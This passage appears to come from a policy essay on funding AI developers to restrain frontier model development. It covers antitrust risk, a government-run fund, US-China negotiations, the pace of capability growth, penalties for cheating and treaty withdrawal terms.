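American courts have considered similar deals, in which makers of brand-name drugs pay generic rivals to settle patent disputes and delay their cheaper versions. *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) concerned a deal over AndroGel, Solvay's patented testosterone gel. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and Actavis agreed to keep its version off the market until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired.

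Suppose the brand-name company earns 500 while it has the market to itself. If a rival enters, prices fall, and the brand-name company earns 200 and the rival 100. Delaying entry is then worth 300 to the brand-name company and costs the rival 100, so both gain from any payment between 100 and 300. Their combined profit is 200 higher than it would be with competition, and patients and insurers pay that extra 200.

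The Supreme Court ruled five to three that such payments can break antitrust law, but it did not ban them outright. Judges must consider how large the payment is, how it compares with the legal costs the payer avoids, and whether it pays for some other service.

A leading AI company that paid a laggard to delay a model would probably be in a weaker legal position than Solvay. A valid patent could have entitled Solvay to keep Actavis off the market without paying, but no AI company has a general right to stop rivals from releasing models. The payment would also protect the leader's sales, so a judge could not easily tell whether the leader had paid for safety or for market share.

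*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that even an unpaid pause is legally risky. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

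The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions:

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Lower than for a direct promise, but still significant |
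| The law requires a pause | Largely disappears |

Features such as firm promises, inspections and penalties would make a pause last, but they are also evidence that the companies have an agreement. In September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Companies that accepted could create evidence for a lawsuit against themselves.

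On 18 September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety talks would need a waiver from antitrust law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would not wait for one.

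AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their lead (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Guidance could reassure companies about federal regulators, but Felstead notes that it would not bind state attorneys general.

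### A scheme run by a government

A government could avoid most of these problems by writing the limit into law and paying the laggards itself. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies would not need to discuss release dates, and each would deal separately with a public fund that checked its costs.

Who controlled the money would matter more than where it came from. Congress could tax the leading companies to finance the fund, but if those companies chose the recipients and set the terms, a court might treat the fund as an agreement among the companies themselves.

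A public fund would also partly answer the "moat-digging" complaint, because money would flow from leaders to smaller rivals. But it would still pay those rivals to compete less, and customers would have fewer new products to choose from. Legislators would have to believe the reduction in risk was worth it. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

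### The United States and China in late 2026

Antitrust law would be a much smaller obstacle to a deal between governments. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models.

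After the meeting, Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment restricts how armies use AI but not how powerful the models become. It is also very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot easily see who made a decision.

The U.S. and Chinese governments describe the risk differently. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for joint work on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two months earlier, Bessent had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

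China's state broadcaster published what many observers took to be the government's conditions for talks, which were that the United States should separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition and should first prove that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders are probably more worried about humans losing control of an American model than of a Chinese one. If so, American restraint may be worth more to China than American money, and a shared limit would be much cheaper than paying China to stop alone.

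Chips are the most plausible payment, but the United States is tightening China's access to them. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. In the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s and was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

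Those weak orders cast doubt on how much restraint China would accept in exchange for more H200s. China might value better chips, or reliable access to them, but Washington considers those chips the most dangerous to share. Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that export controls were slowing China but could not stop it from eventually getting more computing power. If they are right, chips will be worth less as payment each year.

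The dispute over copying causes a similar problem for model access. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the United States gave China access to its best models in return for accepting limits, Chinese developers could use that access to catch up, and distillation could help them do so while staying within a limit on computing power.

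### A three-year budget and a 3.6-month doubling

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. A model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The table compares this pace with the ozone fund's.

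| Ozone payments | Time taken | Doublings at METR's pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From China's proposal of a fund to its opening | 22 months | 6 |
| Average project | 31 months | 9 |
| Budget period | 3 years | 10 |
| From the rise in CFC-11 emissions to its discovery | About 5 years | 17 |

Ten doublings multiply the length of a task by about a thousand. The estimate of the pace seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. Even if the doubling time were 10 per cent longer, the length would grow more than five-hundredfold in three years. The reanalysis found the task lengths less certain, with one possible error as large as a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at METR's pace.

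An effective limit would slow this trend, so the comparison matters most before countries agree to one and for countries that stay outside it. It also matters if a treaty limits only computing power. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after two years. To prevent this, the treaty would have to lower the limit or restrict research, which is harder to inspect than computing power.

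The fund could still set its budget every three years if other decisions were made faster. Inspectors could report continuously and release money monthly, as Ukraine and Russia scheduled their exchange of warheads for fuel. A small technical body could adjust the limit between budgets. Scher and colleagues want a small governing council, partly so that it can change the rules quickly. Recipients would then be accepting terms that might tighten after they signed, so they would probably ask for more money or an easier way to withdraw.

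### Penalties that would have to accompany payment

A laggard has a reason to comply only if cheating is likely to cost it more than it gains. Suppose it would keep the gains from cheating even if inspectors caught it. Then the deal holds if

*d*(*F* + *S*) > *G*

where *d* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the money it would forfeit, *S* is the cost of other penalties and *G* is the gain from cheating.

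If a laggard would gain $10 billion by cheating and has $4 billion in payments still to receive, deterring it with a 50 per cent chance of detection requires other penalties worth more than $16 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent reduces that to $8.5 billion. After the last payment, the laggard has nothing left to forfeit, so the other penalties must exceed $20 billion at a 50 per cent chance of detection or $12.5 billion at 80 per cent. Better inspections can replace some punishment, but payments alone would not be enough at any point in this example.

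Members of an AI treaty could cut off a violator's chips, cloud computing and spare parts, and impose the economic sanctions and visa bans that Scher and colleagues propose. These penalties would hurt a company that depends on imported hardware more than a state that makes its own chips. The United States also cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell, but it could make that threat if it first supplied some under inspection.

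Later punishment may not deter cheating if the cheater could win the whole race, because the winner might be strong enough to ignore it. Members would then need a way to stop a forbidden run while it was happening. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a proposal in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and he expects that without it, a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation.

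### How a recipient could leave

States are more likely to sign a treaty they can leave, but an easy exit makes the restraint worth less to the payer. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members that gave notice at once could resume work before the outsider caught up. In a study of 86 international agreements, nearly three-quarters had notice periods longer than four months.

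The same notice period might not protect a payer from a recipient. The United States leads China by about seven months, according to Finke, and would keep that lead if both resumed work on the same day. But a laggard could use its payments to stockpile chips and plan its next model, then give notice when it was ready. Payments would need to stop on the day the recipient gave notice, and inspectors would need to stay until the notice expired. The fund could also hold back part of each instalment until the recipient had completed the full term.

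A fixed end date creates a similar problem for everyone at once. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. He prefers a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Members would then raise the limit gradually as developers met those conditions. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the Montreal Protocol and the NPT, sets out conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

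Payments would also affect the decision to relax the limit. A leader paying for restraint would want to declare AI safe early, because it would save money and could resume development. A laggard that earned more from the fund than from its own models would want the limit to continue. Both would have a financial reason to dispute the evidence, so neither should choose the experts who judge it.
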